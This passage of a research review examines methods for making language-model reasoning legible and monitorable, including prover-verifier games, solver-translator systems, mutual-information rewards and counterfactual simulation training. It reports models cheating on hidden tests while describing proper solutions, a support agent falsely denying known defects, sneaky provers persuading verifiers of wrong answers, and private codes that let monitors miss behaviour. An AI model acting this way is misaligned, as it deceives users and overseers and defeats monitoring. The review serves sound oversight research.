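That result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The starting model had learned from human-written derivations, so its solutions were already easy to check, and the game returned the prover's solutions to that level but did not improve on it. The outcome-reward run may also have produced legible solutions at an earlier, less accurate stage. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped it sooner, but they knew of no principled way to choose when. Comparing the game's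 prover with an outcome-reward prover of the same accuracy would be most informative.

The 45-second time limit makes the results harder to interpret, since people may fail to judge a long solution only because they run out of time. Roytburg and colleagues found that longer chains of thought usually helped weak models, which have no such deadline. The outcome reward may therefore have done some of its damage by making solutions longer, which might not be a problem for a person with ten minutes. The late solutions were also unintelligible in places, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

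The choice of problems may also have affected the results. The study used only problems for which a prover had produced both right and wrong solutions. A more accurate prover makes its mistakes on harder problems, so people may have checked its solutions to harder problems. If so, the harm from the outcome reward was smaller than it looks, and the helpful prover's improvement was larger.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker because it comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. People's accuracy on these solutions fell over the rounds, as one would expect if errors that fool a small model also fool people. But the ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, with a minute for each solution, so fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have made it look smaller than it was. The pilot also found no significant improvement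 with provers rewarded only for convincing the verifier. If that result is reliable, convincing a small model is not enough to help people.

Establishing soundness for human readers would require a different kind of study. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person checking a fixed system's answers, with separate limits on how often the person accepts a wrong answer and how often they reject a right one. It also distinguishes a guarantee that holds against every prover from an average error over a set of tasks. Kirchner and colleagues' human results are averages that combine both kinds of error. A reader who becomes more trusting could therefore get the same score as one who becomes more careful if the set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

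### The legibility tax

A legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its solutions easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the original game's prover was about 60% accurate on school arithmetic, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI itself reports that the game produced half as much improvement as the outcome reward.

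Some of this loss probably comes from the training method. The reward is sometimes higher for a convincing wrong solution than for a correct one that is hard to follow. The helpful and sneaky provers also share weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was also learning to produce wrong solutions.

The rest may come from using the same text to find a solution and to present it. A model searching for a solution benefits from trying things and going back over them, while a short argument without detours is easier for a verifier to check. The prover has nowhere else to work, so it has to search in the text that it will be judged on.

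Other methods have avoided this loss of accuracy, so it isn't an inevitable result of making reasoning readable. Jiao and colleagues' tandem writer was nearly as accurate as one trained with plain GRPO. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a similar trade-off and adds supervised training on correctness to a reward for reasoning that other models can continue. It reports improvements in both accuracy and faithfulness.

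### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and a second could turn its working into a legible proof. They expected this to preserve accuracy and avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought, because such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver with an outcome reward and then freeze it. A translator reads the problem and the solver's working, and writes a new solution for the verifier.

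The translator also has two roles. In the one Kim and Lee call faithful, it must keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier, which is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness in the usual sense. In the sneaky role, the translator also sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. The original required every answer to be correct, which they consider unnatural because a model can write checkable solutions to some problems and still get others wrong. In their version, the verifier only has to accept the translator's solution when its answer is correct.

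They prove that the game is in equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy, exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. In this game, the verifier commits first to a strategy that accounts for the translator's best response.

Anil and colleagues showed that if the prover commits to a strategy before the verifier does, it does best by sending messages that contain no information about the truth, because the verifier would use any informative message to reject its false claims.

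### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that an error-free verifier is available, lets the translator produce any text, and defines a correct solution as one with the right final answer. These assumptions don't require the verifier to be weak. A verifier that already knew every answer would be complete and sound, and the translator could then satisfy the theorem by writing only the final answer, such as "168". The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee valid steps or readable text. If the game produces them, it is because a real verifier needs help judging whether an answer is right.

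The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day identify two obstacles. First, soundness concerns the worst case, while training usually reduces the average error on a sample. Second, a verifier that moves first has to anticipate how the prover will respond, and the exact calculation is intractable for large networks. In practice the verifier learns from solutions written by earlier provers, so its examples don't include attacks that none of them produced.

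The rewards used in practice also differ from those in the theorem, which requires any solution that fits the role to earn more than any solution that doesn't. Kim and Lee's training reward gives −2 both to a translation that changes the solver's answer and to one that preserves the answer but convinces the verifier less than average.

The earlier theory also has gaps. Anil and colleagues proved that training converges in a very simple game, but when the verifier moves first, their proof covers only starting points near the equilibrium. They warned that systems used before they reach equilibrium might behave unexpectedly. Hammond and Adam-Day later showed that relaxing that paper's restrictions on strategies can give a one-message game equilibria that are not valid proof systems. Their own version lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds.

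### Almost no loss of accuracy, by design

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B-chat as both the solver and the translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained for eight rounds on school arithmetic and tested on 1,024 problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9 |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3 |

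The translated solutions kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so only about two of the 1,024 answers changed. But the translator's prompt contains that answer and tells the translator to end with it, so the high agreement shows that the translator can copy an answer reliably and is only weak evidence about the quality of the explanation leading to it.

The original game also did far worse in Kim and Lee's experiments than in OpenAI's, with a gap of almost 35 points between the two provers, compared with about 20. Kim and Lee used much smaller models, a different training algorithm and a different loss for the verifier, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped the game in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also note that their prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, and that this could be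 another main cause of its low accuracy. A fairer test would give the ordinary prover a private scratchpad as long as the solver's.

No person read the translations, and Kim and Lee call the improvement in their legibility qualitative. Their printed example gives reason for caution. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The translation from before the game is wordy but includes both steps. The round 8 translation is much shorter, but it calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

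The sneaky translation from the same round calculates 126 in the same way and gives it as the answer. The two texts differ mainly in the last line, so a reader can only tell which is right by working out the missing step. A verifier that can add two numbers can do this. On a harder problem, the missing step might be the one a weak reader most needs. This is only one example, but it shows how training against a model reader can remove what an explanation should supply.

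### What a translation keeps and what it may lose

The final answer is the only part of the solver's work that a translation is certain to keep, because it is the only part the reward checks. The prompt tells the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. If the solver reached the right answer by a lucky mistake, the translator could replace the mistake with a valid step. That would help someone checking the answer, but it would hide how the solver got there.

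Some of what disappears would also be useful to other readers. A solver's working may contain the kind of false starts and doubts that student models seem to learn from. Doubts also help a person decide how far to trust the answer.

Solutions with wrong answers are the hardest case. The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator has to present those answers as clearly as the others. In the theoretical game, it gets a higher reward for making them convincing. The training reward is meant to correct this by reversing the sign of above-average scores when the solver is wrong, but the correction is too weak. With four translations per group, a standardised score can't exceed about 1.7, so the most convincing defence of a wrong answer gets about −1.7 at worst, while an unconvincing one gets −2. The translator therefore still does better by being more convincing than average.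 The outcome then depends on whether the reader can resist a polished argument for a wrong answer, which neither the accuracy nor the agreement figure measures.

The separation does have an advantage for safety monitoring, because no reward has pushed the solver's chain of thought to look acceptable to a reader. Developers could show users the translation and let monitors read the original. The value of this monitoring depends on how well the original reveals the solver's reasoning, which is often uncertain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Even a clear translation of such text would describe reasoning that may not have determined the answer.

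### Problems near the verifier's limit

School arithmetic is an easy setting for all these games because a small model can check each line even if it can't solve the whole problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model question another about its answers, without training either. The paper points out that a verifier near the limit of its ability may both reject sound arguments (a failure of completeness) and miss flawed ones (a failure of soundness). On GPQA's science questions, the method worked well in chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the answers.

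A verifier can sometimes check more if it can ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o-mini to judge whether programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. They had inserted small bugs into half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. Verifiers trained in every type of prover-verifier game did better than one trained alone, but the largest gains, of around 11%, came when the verifier could exchange several messages with the prover. A written explanation has to anticipate a reader's questions, and a prover that only ever sends one message gets little practice at learning what readers ask.

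Another approach is to strengthen the verifier along with the prover. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to judge whole proofs and used its scores to reward the model that writes them. As the proofs got harder to judge, the developers used more computation to check them and trained a better verifier on the results. The system reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proof writer also learned to grade proofs as the verifier does and to revise its work until it could find nothing more to fix. This training should make proofs more rigorous, but a proof that satisfies a strong checker may still skip steps that a weaker model, or a person with 45 seconds, would need.

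## Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model's own answer

Transfer rewards, student rewards and prover-verifier games all favour explanations that help a reader reach or recognise the right answer. But someone monitoring a model often needs to know what the model will do, even when it does the wrong thing. For that purpose, a chain of thought is good if a reader can use it to predict the model's output.

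In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) give an example of an explanation that helps a reader solve a problem but not predict the model's answer. They asked a model for a program that computes the nth tetrahedral number and showed it two of the tests. Its chain of thought gave the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, but the program only returned 35 for n = 5 and 56 for n = 6, the answers to the two visible tests. A reader could use the formula to find the right answer for n = 7, which is 84, but would be wrong to predict that the program returns 84, because it returns nothing. After further training, a version of the same model wrote that it would return 35 and 56 and handle no other cases. That explanation describes the program exactly, though it doesn't help a reader compute tetrahedral numbers.

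### A reward based on mutual information

Anwar and colleagues wanted to reward reasoning that makes the output predictable, without choosing a reader or deciding in advance which behaviours matter. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt $X$, a chain of thought $Z$ and an output $O$, it is

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(O \mid X, Z)}{p(O \mid X)}\right]$$

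The numerator is the probability of the output given the prompt and the chain of thought. The denominator is the output's probability given the prompt alone, averaged over all the chains of thought the model might write.

Suppose a model solves a coding problem properly half the time and cheats on the tests the other half. If its reasoning looks the same in both cases, the mutual information between its reasoning and whether it cheats is zero. If one kind of reasoning always precedes a proper solution and another always precedes cheating, the mutual information is one bit. It is also one bit if the model always cheats after promising a proper solution and always solves the problem properly after promising to cheat, because mutual information measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, not whether the reasoning is true.

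To estimate it, the researchers sample $n$ chains of thought with their outputs for each prompt, as GRPO does anyway. The model then computes $p_{ik}$, the probability that it would have given output $i$ after chain $k$. The reward for sample $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \cdots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. The calculation needs no correct answers, labels or monitor.

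In this invented example with four samples, each output is a single token, either F for a program that uses a formula or S for one that stores the test answers. The logarithms are natural.

| Chain of thought | Output | Probability of that output after this chain | Average over all four chains | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the formula." | F | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.26 | +0.20 |
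| "Apply the formula." | F | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.26 | +0.20 |
| "Store the test answers." | S | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.81 | +1.63 | +1.19 |
| "Write a function." | S | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 | −1.11 | −1.58 |

The vague chain gets the lowest reward and the open plan to cheat gets the highest, because S is the less likely output and the plan makes S much more predictable. The reward does not depend on whether the output is correct.

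Without a cap on rewards, training would push the model away from the two clear chains that lead to proper solutions. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so training concentrates on the least informative chains. In this example, the cap makes the advantages of both clear chains positive.

The logarithm in the reward also cannot exceed $\log n$, because the average includes the output's own chain. A chain reaches that maximum once none of the other sampled chains could have led to its output. To maximize this term, a chain therefore only needs to distinguish its output from a handful of others, and further detail adds no reward. Because the output is a whole text, a chain can also earn reward by previewing the output's exact wording, which few readers would care about.

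A model might raise its score by inventing a private code, such as starting with "First" before one kind of output and "Next" before another. To discourage this, the researchers limit how far the output probabilities after a given chain of thought can move from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; R_{\text{MI}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(O \mid X, Z) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(O \mid X, Z)\big) \le \epsilon$$

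Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $R_{\text{MI}}$ is the capped reward, $D_{\chi^2}$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $\epsilon$ sets how much change the researchers allow. The reward affects only the chain of thought, and the limit affects only the output.

The model can still change which chains of thought it writes, and therefore what it does. A model that secretly cheats can become more predictable by admitting that it will cheat, which the researchers call revelation. It can also switch to honest reasoning that leads to a proper solution, which they call replacement. The reward favours neither, so the result depends on which one the starting model can reach more easily.

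### Models whose reasoning had become less informative

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. One had learned to write less, another had been trained under pressure from a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents.

The model trained for brevity was GPT-OSS-120B. A language model rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 for how completely they covered the reasoning and how easily a person could follow them. On GPQA's science questions, brevity training had lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training raised it to 3.66, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered less on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro (42%) and on AIME (24%). Accuracy rose from 44.3% to 46.6% on GPQA and from 58.8% to 64.2% on AIME. The model had scored 77.9% on AIME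 before brevity training.

Rewarding the model just for writing more raised its GPQA rating to 3.70, with chains of thought about 50% longer. These results are therefore weak evidence that rewarding mutual information has any benefit beyond that of added length, except that it uses fewer tokens.

The coding results are stronger. Training under pressure from a monitor that sees only the chain of thought had led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to often describe a proper solution in its reasoning, then write a program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The figures in the table are averages over several training runs, except those for the starting model.

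| Model | Programs that cheat (%) | Cheating that the monitor detects (%) | Other programs flagged by mistake (%) | Fully correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 11.2 |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 | 48.6 |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Length reward | 64.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 26.5 |

The length reward produced chains of thought as long as those in the second row, but the monitor still missed nearly all the cheating. The model trained on mutual information became easier to monitor and better at the task. Most of the improvement in its behaviour came from replacing its old chains of thought with new ones. When the researchers gave the starting model the new chains of thought, it wrote fully correct programs for 47.6% of problems, compared with 12.0% after its own reasoning.

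Even so, the monitor missed more than half of the remaining cheating. For one problem, finding the smallest number in a list, the chain of thought described a plan to use Python's standard function, but the program returned stored answers. In a related analysis, the monitor detected 65 of 88 cheating programs that matched their chains of thought, but only 6 of 56 that didn't. In most of the cases it missed in the second group, the text probably lacked the information needed to detect the cheating, so a more capable monitor could not have detected it either.

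The third model, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-support agent and often denied product defects that it knew about. Training reduced false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and a monitor detected 93.1% of the false denials after training, up from 39.5% before. These are averages of only two runs, which ended with very different denial rates.

### Ordinary models

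The researchers also trained models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. Two monitors read part of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chain of thought about a potentially harmful request and predicted whether its response would be safe. The table shows each monitor's balanced accuracy as a percentage, which is the average of its accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing would score 50%.

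| Requests from | Monitor | Before training | After mutual-information training | After a length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | GPT-4.1-nano | 60.5 | 70.2 | 53.0 |
| HarmBench | Qwen3.5-35B | 63.8 | 74.6 | 58.6 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4.1-nano | 64.1 | 67.4 | 59.7 |
| StrongREJECT | Qwen3.5-35B | 68.1 | 73.4 | 64.7 |
| SORRY-Bench | GPT-4.1-nano | 61.3 | 66.1 | 56.2 |
| SORRY-Bench | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.5 | 69.8 | 61.4 |

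All six scores rose, but the smaller gains are uncertain because each benchmark had only 60 to 135 test questions. The chains of thought became slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't explain the improvement.

On HarmBench, most of the gain seems to have come from the model writing fewer plans that it didn't carry out. Among partial chains that led to a safe response, the share containing a plan to comply with the harmful request fell from 69% before training to 24% after. Cutting the reasoning short did not change the safety of the response any more than it had before training, so the reasoning may describe the decision better without influencing it more.

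The original GPT-OSS-120B, before any brevity training, had little room for improvement. Its GPQA rating rose from 3.79 to 3.84, and its chains of thought grew by almost half. Accuracy showed no clear loss, going from 50.4% to 49.6% on GPQA and from 77.9% to 80.8% on AIME. The limit on output changes seems important. When the researchers removed it in the brevity experiment, GPQA accuracy was 27.4% instead of 46.6%, and the ratings were lower too.

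### Copied answers and reasons that never vary

The easiest way to make an output predictable is to write it in the chain of thought first. After training, 35% of the coding model's chains of thought contained text copied from the final program, compared with none before. Copying didn't explain the improvement in monitoring, since the monitor still detected 35.6% of the cheating after the researchers deleted the copies. But the reward does little to discourage copying. In a test on 50 GPQA questions, the original reasoning received 97% as much reward as a chain containing only the answer.

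Reasoning that copies the answer does predict the output, so copying isn't exactly cheating. But it is useless to a reader who can already see the output and wants to know what the model would do next time.

Mutual information also misses any reason that is the same in every sample for a given prompt. The loan model in *Do models say what they learn?* rejected every American applicant and never gave nationality as a reason. If it rejects the same American in all eight samples, the decision is already certain from the prompt. A chain of thought that states the real reason then adds no information about the decision, so the reward would give the model no incentive to state it. Finding the rule requires changing the applicant's nationality and checking whether the decision changes.

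### Predicting the model's answers to related questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a test called counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question and the model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a different question. If the explanation gives no basis for a prediction, the person can decline to make one. The paper scores explanations on precision (whether the predictions match the model's answers) and generality (whether the explanation also applies to new inputs).

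A model might explain its answer about one patient by saying that mean arterial pressure is the midpoint of the two blood-pressure figures. A reader would then expect it to answer 100 for a second patient at 130 over 70. If the model does answer 100, the explanation has made its behaviour predictable, even though the correct answer is 90. Repeating the first patient's answer in the explanation would not have helped the reader predict the second. In Hong and Roth's version of this test, the predictor received the original answer whether or not it also received the explanation, so the explanation's benefit could not have come from revealing that answer.

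Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the test into a training signal. In their main setting, they add a cue to a question, such as "I think the answer is no", and use the same question without the cue as the related input. Each round of training has the following steps:

1. The writer answers both versions, writing a chain of thought for each.
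2. Another model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, together with the writer's reasoning and answer, and predicts the writer's answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the writer rewrites its own reasoning to admit the influence of the cue. It has up to ten attempts to produce a text that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
4. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

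For a question $x$ with a successful reasoning and answer $(r^+, y^+)$ and a failed one $(r^-, y^-)$, the loss that training minimises is

$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\, R \log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

with a tiny constant inside the second logarithm to keep it finite. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning improved or worsened the simulator's prediction compared with seeing the answer alone.

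In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called the act minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and again answered no. The new reasoning supports yes even though the model answers no, so it would be a poor guide for someone judging the donut question. But it lets a reader correctly predict that the model would say yes if the user had given no opinion.

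Hase and Potts measure success with the geometric mean of the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. For GPT-OSS-120B, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, a set of questions about logical entailment, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could raise detection by always claiming that a cue had influenced it.

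The improvement carried over to six kinds of cue absent from training and, in a smaller model, to three new datasets. It barely carried over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favour an answer. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points.

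Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. Rewriting also scored higher on new cues (81% against about 67%) and left the length of the chains of thought almost unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning made them about a third longer. The rewritten text has the same weakness as an explanation from a teacher that already knows the solution, because it describes an influence that the researchers had established by comparing two answers and that the writer may not have noticed while reasoning.

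Training improved the simulator's accuracy much less, by about two points, when a language model generated ordinary related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The researchers kept only questions where the writer and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by solving the problem itself. On two of the four datasets, accuracy improved as much when the simulator did not see the reasoning, so the writer's answers had become more consistent but its explanations had not become more useful. Gains did not transfer between cues and ordinary questions in either direction. The large gains on cues therefore seem to come from learning to disclose one particular kind of influence, which is valuable but much narrower than learning to explain how one answers questions.

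### Whether the text informs other readers

A chain of thought can be informative when measured by the model's own probabilities and still mean nothing to anyone else. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the mutual-information work, proves that this information is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to succeed. The monitor may be unable to extract the information from the text, or may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

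Anwar and colleagues' study tests this better than most, because its reward involves no reader except the model itself. Any improvement for a different model is therefore a benefit to a new reader. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3.5-35B both predicted the safety of responses more accurately, and Qwen3-32B detected far more of the support agent's false denials. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also rated the brevity-trained model's reasoning 0.18 to 0.19 points higher after the new training, but they did not have to predict anything from it.

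The coding result is weaker evidence about new readers because its monitor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was the model the writer was trained from. It might have recognised habits that an unrelated model would miss. The starting model's success with the new chains of thought has the same limitation.

It is less clear why the text remained readable. The limit on output changes should discourage a private code, but the coding model trained without that limit didn't seem to develop one either. Its monitor detected more of the cheating, and the starting model, given the trained model's reasoning, wrote correct programs about as often as the trained model did. Perhaps plain language is the easiest way for a model that learned from human writing to make its output predictable. The text might not stay readable with longer training, or in a model better at controlling its chain of thought, an ability that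 Wang and colleagues saw improve after reinforcement learning. In Anwar and colleagues' brevity experiment, such control changed little, with compliance with instructions about the reasoning going from 6.1% to between 6.0% and 7.0% after adjusting for length.

Hase and Potts provide less evidence on whether explanations work for new readers, because a simulator takes part in the training and the same simulator was apparently used for their main results. They obtained large gains with both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 as simulators, so the method doesn't depend on one particular reader. Training with one and testing with the other would show whether the explanations still work for a reader that wasn't used in training.

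## Readers and tasks that training never used

A reader's score can rise during training because the writer's text contains more of what any reader needs, or because it better suits that reader's habits. Suppose the reader that supplies the reward handles decimals well, often makes mistakes with fractions, and always works out unit conversions without help. The writer will learn to use decimals and leave out the conversions. The decimals don't hurt other readers, but some will need the missing conversions.

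*Emergent Communication* (2022), an analysis of games in which two neural networks invent a code, separates these effects mathematically. A speaker sees an object $x$ and sends a message $m$. The listener then gives each possible object a probability, $\rho(x \mid m)$. If both networks train to make the right object as probable as possible, their average loss has two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \rho(x \mid m)\big] = H(x \mid m) + \mathbb{E}_m\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(x \mid m)\big)\Big]$$

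The entropy $H(x \mid m)$ is the uncertainty about $x$ that the message would leave even for a perfect listener. The rest of the loss, called the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual listener's interpretation is from the perfect listener's. The paper finds that the networks overfit in the co-adaptation loss.

For a maths problem, we can't use this split to identify which explanations are good for everyone. The question already determines the answer, so a perfect reader needs no explanation, and the entropy of the answer given the question is zero with or without one. Explanations help only because real readers are limited. Since readers are limited in different ways, the only way to find out whether an explanation helps readers in general is to test it on readers that had no influence on training.

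### The held-out-reader gap

Let $g_j$ be the change in reader $j$'s accuracy when it gets the writer's text from after training instead of before. If $T$ is the set of readers that supplied the reward and $H$ is a set that researchers kept out of training, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} g_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j \in H} g_j$$

In this invented example, reader A supplied the reward.

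| Reader | Role | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| B | Held out | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| C | Held out | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The gap is 0.10, as large as A's entire gain, so none of the benefit has generalised. A researcher who reported only the average across the three readers would still see an improvement, from 0.67 to 0.70. If B and C had each gained 0.06, the gap would be 0.04 and most of the benefit would have generalised.

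The gap is not enough by itself, because it is also zero when no reader gains anything. It can also mislead if the readers start at different levels, since a reader that starts at 0.97 cannot gain 0.10. The held-out gain needs a baseline too, because new readers can gain from an outcome reward alone. With Pal and colleagues' Llama model, they gained 19 points this way, so only a gain beyond that would be a benefit of including a reader in the training loop.

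It also matters how much the held-out readers differ from those used in training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is a new reader for a writer that trained with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, but it probably behaves much like the larger model.

### Changing the reader in the transfer reward

Lee and colleagues trained their Qwen2.5-7B writer with three readers supplying the transfer reward. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems that the writer then solved by itself.

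| Training | Single answer | Vote of 16 | Vote of 64 | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 95.2 |
| RLVR, no reader | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B as reader | 77.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B as reader | 77.6 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B as reader | 74.0 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 95.2 |

With the Llama reader, most of the advantage over RLVR disappeared. Single answers were 2.2 points worse, and the result of voting over 64 answers was about the same. The writer still used varied approaches, which suggests that a transfer reward preserves this variety whichever reader supplies it.

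Lee and colleagues conclude that stronger readers tend to give better results in large votes. The two Qwen readers fit that pattern, but the Llama reader did worse than the smaller Qwen reader despite being about as big as the larger one. Perhaps a Qwen writer's text is easier for another Qwen model to continue, so a Qwen reader's reward depends more on the text's quality than on difficulty with an unfamiliar style. Or the Llama reader may be unreliable. It sampled at the high temperature at which the larger untrained Llama writer had done badly, so it would presumably fail on many good prefixes and make the reward noisy. Some of the difference could also be luck, as there are no repeated training runs to compare.

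These figures all describe the writer's own answers, so none of them gives a held-out-reader gap. Lee and colleagues used only the main training reader, Qwen2.5-3B, to test how well a reader could use the text. Their appendices add more cut-off points and stages of training but no other reader. The missing test would take little compute, since the three writers already exist. Giving each writer's prefixes to all three readers would make nine pairings, three of which match a writer with its training partner. If the gains were much larger in those three pairings than in the other six, the writers would have fitted their text to their partners. Because every reader appears in both groups, differences in the readers' ability would largely cancel out.

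Cetin and colleagues, who trained a teacher model on rewards from a student model, come a little closer to testing new readers. They found that a second student gave numerically similar rewards, but this is to be expected because both students were 7B Qwen models. A 32B student that had supplied no reward later did well with the teacher's text, but it was also a Qwen model.

In Cetin and colleagues' examples, the DeepSeek-R1 passages that scored poorly mentioned using a calculator or included brief jokes. The researchers suspect these quirks come from the data behind R1's underlying model. Removing them should help most readers, but the reward may introduce the Qwen student's own quirks because it favors text to which that model assigns high probability.

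### Codes that strangers could not read

Older research shows how large the gap can become. Between 2019 and 2023, several teams trained small neural networks to play Lewis signalling games, named after the philosopher David Lewis. One network, the speaker, sees an object and sends a short string of initially meaningless symbols. Another, the listener, has to identify the object from that string, and both score higher when it succeeds.

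Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, arranged 20 pairs of speaker and listener networks in a ring. Each pair trained only with itself and its immediate neighbours. On photographs, accuracy was 97.1% between networks that had trained together and 5.4% between networks that had not. On artificial objects described by four attributes, the figures were 99.9% and 7.8%. Accuracy between networks that had not trained together was higher earlier in training, but it fell after about ten passes through the data as the networks overfitted their codes to their training partners.

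Adding more partners is an obvious remedy, but it often failed. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) had populations of 1, 10 and 50 pairs identify a photograph among 1,024 candidates. Accuracy on new photographs from ImageNet was 96.1% with 1 pair, 95.8% with 10 and 95.3% with 50. On photographs of faces, the corresponding figures were 89.0%, 91.1% and 90.7%, and the best of ten separately trained single pairs also reached 90.7%. Larger populations helped more when the speakers also learned to imitate the most successful speaker among them. With 50 pairs, this raised accuracy on faces to 92.8%.

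Michel and colleagues' explanation is that listeners in the usual set-up learn from every speaker they meet. Each listener can therefore learn several codes at once, so the speakers have no reason to agree on one. The researchers show that when all speakers and listeners are connected and training has settled, the population is optimized for the same kind of objective whatever its size.

To fix this, they let each listener learn only from its own speaker, but still rewarded speakers when neighbouring listeners understood them. Neighbours could then understand a speaker only if its code was close to theirs. Accuracy with unfamiliar partners rose from 5.4% to 96.2% on photographs. On the artificial objects it reached only 40.4% and varied widely between pairs.

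Larger populations can also help when their members differ. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) first confirmed that larger populations of identical networks did no better than smaller ones. When the networks learned at different speeds, larger populations developed more structured and more stable codes. Human groups seem to get this benefit without anyone arranging it. Rita and colleagues cite an experiment with 150 people in which larger groups invented simpler and more consistent codes.

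Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, replaced the listener instead of adding more listeners. Their speaker described 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, using two symbols. In one version, the speaker trained with the same listener for 300,000 rounds. In another, an untrained listener took over every 6,000 rounds, so the speaker had to teach its code 50 times.

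Both speakers ended with a success rate of about 97%, but new listeners learned the second speaker's code faster. On a measure of order, where 1 means that similar objects always get similar messages, that code's score rose to 0.59, while the code of the speaker with one permanent listener fell to 0.51. In one of the best codes, the first symbol gave the colour and the second gave the shape, so a listener that had learned "red" and "star" could recognise a red star.

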